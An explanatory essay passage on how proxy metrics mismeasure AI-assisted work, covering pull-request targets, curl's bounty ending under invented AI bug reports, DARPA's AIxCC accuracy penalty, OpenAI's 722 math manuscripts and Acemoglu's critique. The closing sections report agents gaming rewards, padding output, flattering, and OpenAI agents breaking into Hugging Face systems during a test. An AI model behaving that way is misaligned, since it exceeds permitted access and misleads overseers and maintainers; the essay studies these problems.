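Output rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but AI may not explain all of the rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Two other methods, which compared each new user only with developers who had not yet started, gave average rises of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

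They also looked for signs that developers were gaming the target. Output barely changed when the company announced the target, and rose only as each developer used AI more. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Pull requests for new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. This is good evidence that developers were doing more work, though He and colleagues say it does not show what the added code was worth.

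The merge rate is also weak evidence of whether the code was correct. It fell only slightly, but the way reviewers checked the code had changed. Suppose 80% of changes are sound, and reviewers accept all of those and half of the rest. The merge rate is then 90%. If only 60% are sound, but hurried reviewers accept all of those and three quarters of the rest, the merge rate is still 90%.

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are better evidence because they happen after review. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly, which counts against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues warn that reverts miss many defects and problems that take longer to appear. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, and the data can't show whether they fixed old faults or new ones.

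In some open-source projects, a merge is even weaker evidence that the code is correct. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI received no explicit review before they were closed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered 224 organizations and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect a few people who submit many pull requests.

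In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests also merged faster than human ones, perhaps because the tasks were smaller. At the company with the target, AI pull requests took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Merge speed is therefore a poor guide to quality.

### More code without more downloads

The measured effect of AI can be much smaller when output is counted later in the process. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). If coding activity rose by the full 180%, each release now involves more than twice as much of it as before.

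One explanation is that much of the extra code is useless. The extra work might also improve each release, or be waiting for review and testing. None of the three measures shows whether the code is correct. Downloads depend on how many people want a program, so correctly fixing a little-used program would hardly change them, and a faulty program can be popular.

More output can also be a real gain that download counts don't measure. The company that He and colleagues studied sells an online service, so customers don't download each improvement. If its developers are fixing more bugs and adding features that customers use, doubling the number of pull requests has some value even if each one is no better than before. But spending on Anthropic's coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. These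 figures exclude the time people spent on review.

Neither study shows what would happen if developers trained a model to maximize merged pull requests. Such a model would have no colleagues, customers or reputation to consider, unlike the engineers in the company study.

### Bug reports that are cheap to write

The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, began paying rewards for reports of security flaws in April 2019. By early 2026 they had paid over $100,000 for about 87 confirmed flaws, according to the technology news site The Stack, or roughly $1,150 each. The count was checked because they paid only for confirmed flaws, but there was no penalty for submitting a mistaken report.

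Such a scheme can work while a plausible report takes effort to write. If a confirmed report earns B and writing one costs c, a report is worth submitting when its chance of being right is above c/B. With a reward of $1,000 and $200 worth of work, that threshold is 20%. If a chatbot can write the report for $1, the threshold falls to 0.1%. At that rate, the maintainers would have to check about a thousand reports to find one real flaw.

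Chatbots did not make bug reports any easier to check. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, describes reports of imaginary flaws in functions that did not exist in *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*. He explains that the reports were often long and elaborate, and that maintainers had to verify each claim by hand. He had already written about the toll on the project in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). An AI critic may invent faults in the same way, but here the work of checking them fell on people who had not asked for the criticism.

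*The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that the rewards would stop on January 31. The project said that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of piece rates, it is also better to remove a payment when it displaces something worth more than the extra output.

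The project could also have kept the reward and added a penalty. If reporters paid a $50 deposit and lost it when a report was wrong, the threshold in the example would rise from 0.1% to about 5%. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* records that the project threatened to ban and publicly ridicule people who wasted its time. But a ban does little to deter someone who can open another account. The same page notes that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, so rejecting everything written with AI would have meant missing real bugs.

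In the later *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that the project tried taking reports through GitHub, then returned to HackerOne in March. Since then, poor AI reports have stopped being a problem, he writes, although almost every report now involves AI. This fits the idea that the rewards had attracted the poor reports. But the project also changed platforms, and AI models improved over the same months. Stenberg dates the change to the return to HackerOne, not to the end of the rewards.

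### A contest that scored accuracy

DARPA, the research agency of the American defense department, kept the reward and charged for mistakes in its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). This was a two-year contest for systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. In the final in 2025, seven teams' systems examined open-source software for about 143 hours. They could earn up to 2 points for an input that made a program crash and up to 6 for a repair, with fewer points for later submissions. According to its scoring guide, AIxCC (2025) multiplied each team's points on a challenge by

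1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. Crash inputs that did not work again and repairs that fixed nothing lowered r. Repeats of a working crash input did not, but earned no extra points.

Suppose that two teams work on the same challenge, and each correct submission is worth 4 points:

| | Correct | Wrong | r | Points before | Multiplier | Final score |
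|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful team | 10 | 2 | 0.83 | 40 | 0.999 | 40.0 |
| Hasty team | 12 | 28 | 0.30 | 48 | 0.760 | 36.5 |

Under a checked count, the hasty team would win by 48 to 40. The multiplier puts the other team ahead only because the hasty team made 28 wrong submissions. With 12, the hasty team would score 45 and still win.

The rule is very tolerant of guesses. A team with ten correct submissions and no wrong ones would gain on average from adding one with a 0.1% chance of being right. The rule is harshest when about 40% of submissions are accurate. Even then, if all correct submissions are worth the same, another submission raises the expected score when its chance of being right is above about 11%. This is equivalent to earning one point for a right answer and losing about an eighth of a point for a wrong one. That penalty is enough to discourage brute force, as AIxCC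 intended, but a maintainer with little time would want a much higher threshold.

AIxCC was stricter about bundles, in which a team claimed that some combination of a crash, a repair and an outside report concerned the same flaw. A correct bundle earned up to 7 points, and an incorrect one lost the number of points it would have earned, so a team could expect to gain from submitting a bundle only if it was at least about 50% sure the bundle was correct. Teams mostly submitted links that their systems had already established in other work, and two of the seven teams did not try to link outside reports.

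The accuracy rule changed the final ranking. *SoK*, an analysis of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), reports that the team Theori lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy and Trail of Bits lost 0.6. Trail of Bits came second with 219.4 points and Theori third with 210.7. Without the penalties, Theori would have finished ahead of Trail of Bits, by 227.0 points to 220.0. Only 31.7% of Theori's repairs were accurate, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on a few challenges.

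DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) names Team Atlanta as the winner. The team scored 392.8 points and won by a large margin. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of that margin to how reliably the systems kept running, so we can learn little about the accuracy rule from it.

The score was a contest rule rather than a training reward, but teams designed their systems around it. All three systems that could write repairs without first producing a crash delayed submitting those repairs to limit the penalties. Checking submissions was also far easier for the contest than for curl's maintainers, because a program could run each crash input and test each repair.

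### 722 mathematical manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that cover 372 groups of related results and were written largely by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Experts often need months or years to check a major result.

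About 42% of the main results come with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that the results without Lean proofs may contain errors.

On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

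The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but one day of corrections is too little to establish the error rate. That rate depends partly on how many problems the model tried. Suppose it solved 300 of the 4,000, and OpenAI's checks accepted all of those and 2% of the 3,700 failed attempts. OpenAI would then publish 374 results, and 74 of them, about 20%, would be wrong. A check that catches 98% of failures can still leave many errors when most attempts fail. The Lean results should have a much lower error rate, provided someone has checked that the formal statements match the intended theorems.

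Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will have errors that may be serious. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Infobae also reports that opinions of the writing vary widely. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

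Poor writing makes even a correct proof harder to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not follow the paper on one of his favorite problems. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results and got the answer that it was a serious hallucination. That answer is weak evidence against the result, because AI graders may reject valid proofs over harmless omissions.

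If most of the results hold up, the release will be a large gain for mathematics, even with dozens of mistakes. The number 722 doesn't measure that gain, because several manuscripts may cover one result and a minor theorem counts as much as a famous one. It is also a publication count that wasn't used as a reward in training.

### Research that its original authors rejected

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from unpublished research for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering in both case studies, but the original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

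Counting finished projects would have given the agents two out of two, while the experts gave them zero. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and the original authors may have judged the work against their own approach. But they also knew the questions unusually well, so they were probably better at finding faults than a reviewer who had never worked on them. To use such verdicts as a training reward, a developer would need experts like these for every attempt.

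### Simpler metrics and narrower systems

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) argues that leading developers train their models to pursue imperfect measures, such as user approval, benchmark scores and the share of simple tasks completed. He blames this for cheating, overconfidence and flattery. In one of his examples, from July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while pursuing a goal in a test. He proposes changing both what developers measure and what they build.

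Acemoglu recommends simpler metrics that are harder to game, and systems confined to clearly defined areas such as legal work. He suspects that retraining an entire model for each new task also distorts its behavior elsewhere, though he concedes that nobody can be sure. Jose and Stastny's experiment offers some support, since learned gaming spread to unrelated tasks. Golechha and colleagues saw less of this. A narrow system may also be easier to check, as the security contest showed.

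Simple metrics are often easy to game, and the number of merged pull requests is a very simple one. Models trained only on mathematics or on naming emotions still padded their output, so narrow training doesn't prevent gaming. Confining a system to one area may limit the damage, but it still needs the right reward for that area.

He and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice, which is to pair a target with other signals and set goals for how much code people review and how thoroughly. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports this, but the extra signals have to measure something the target misses. At the company with the pull-request target, the number of lines changed rose even faster than the number of pull requests, so adding lines changed as a second signal would only have made the results look better. But the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell by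 almost half.
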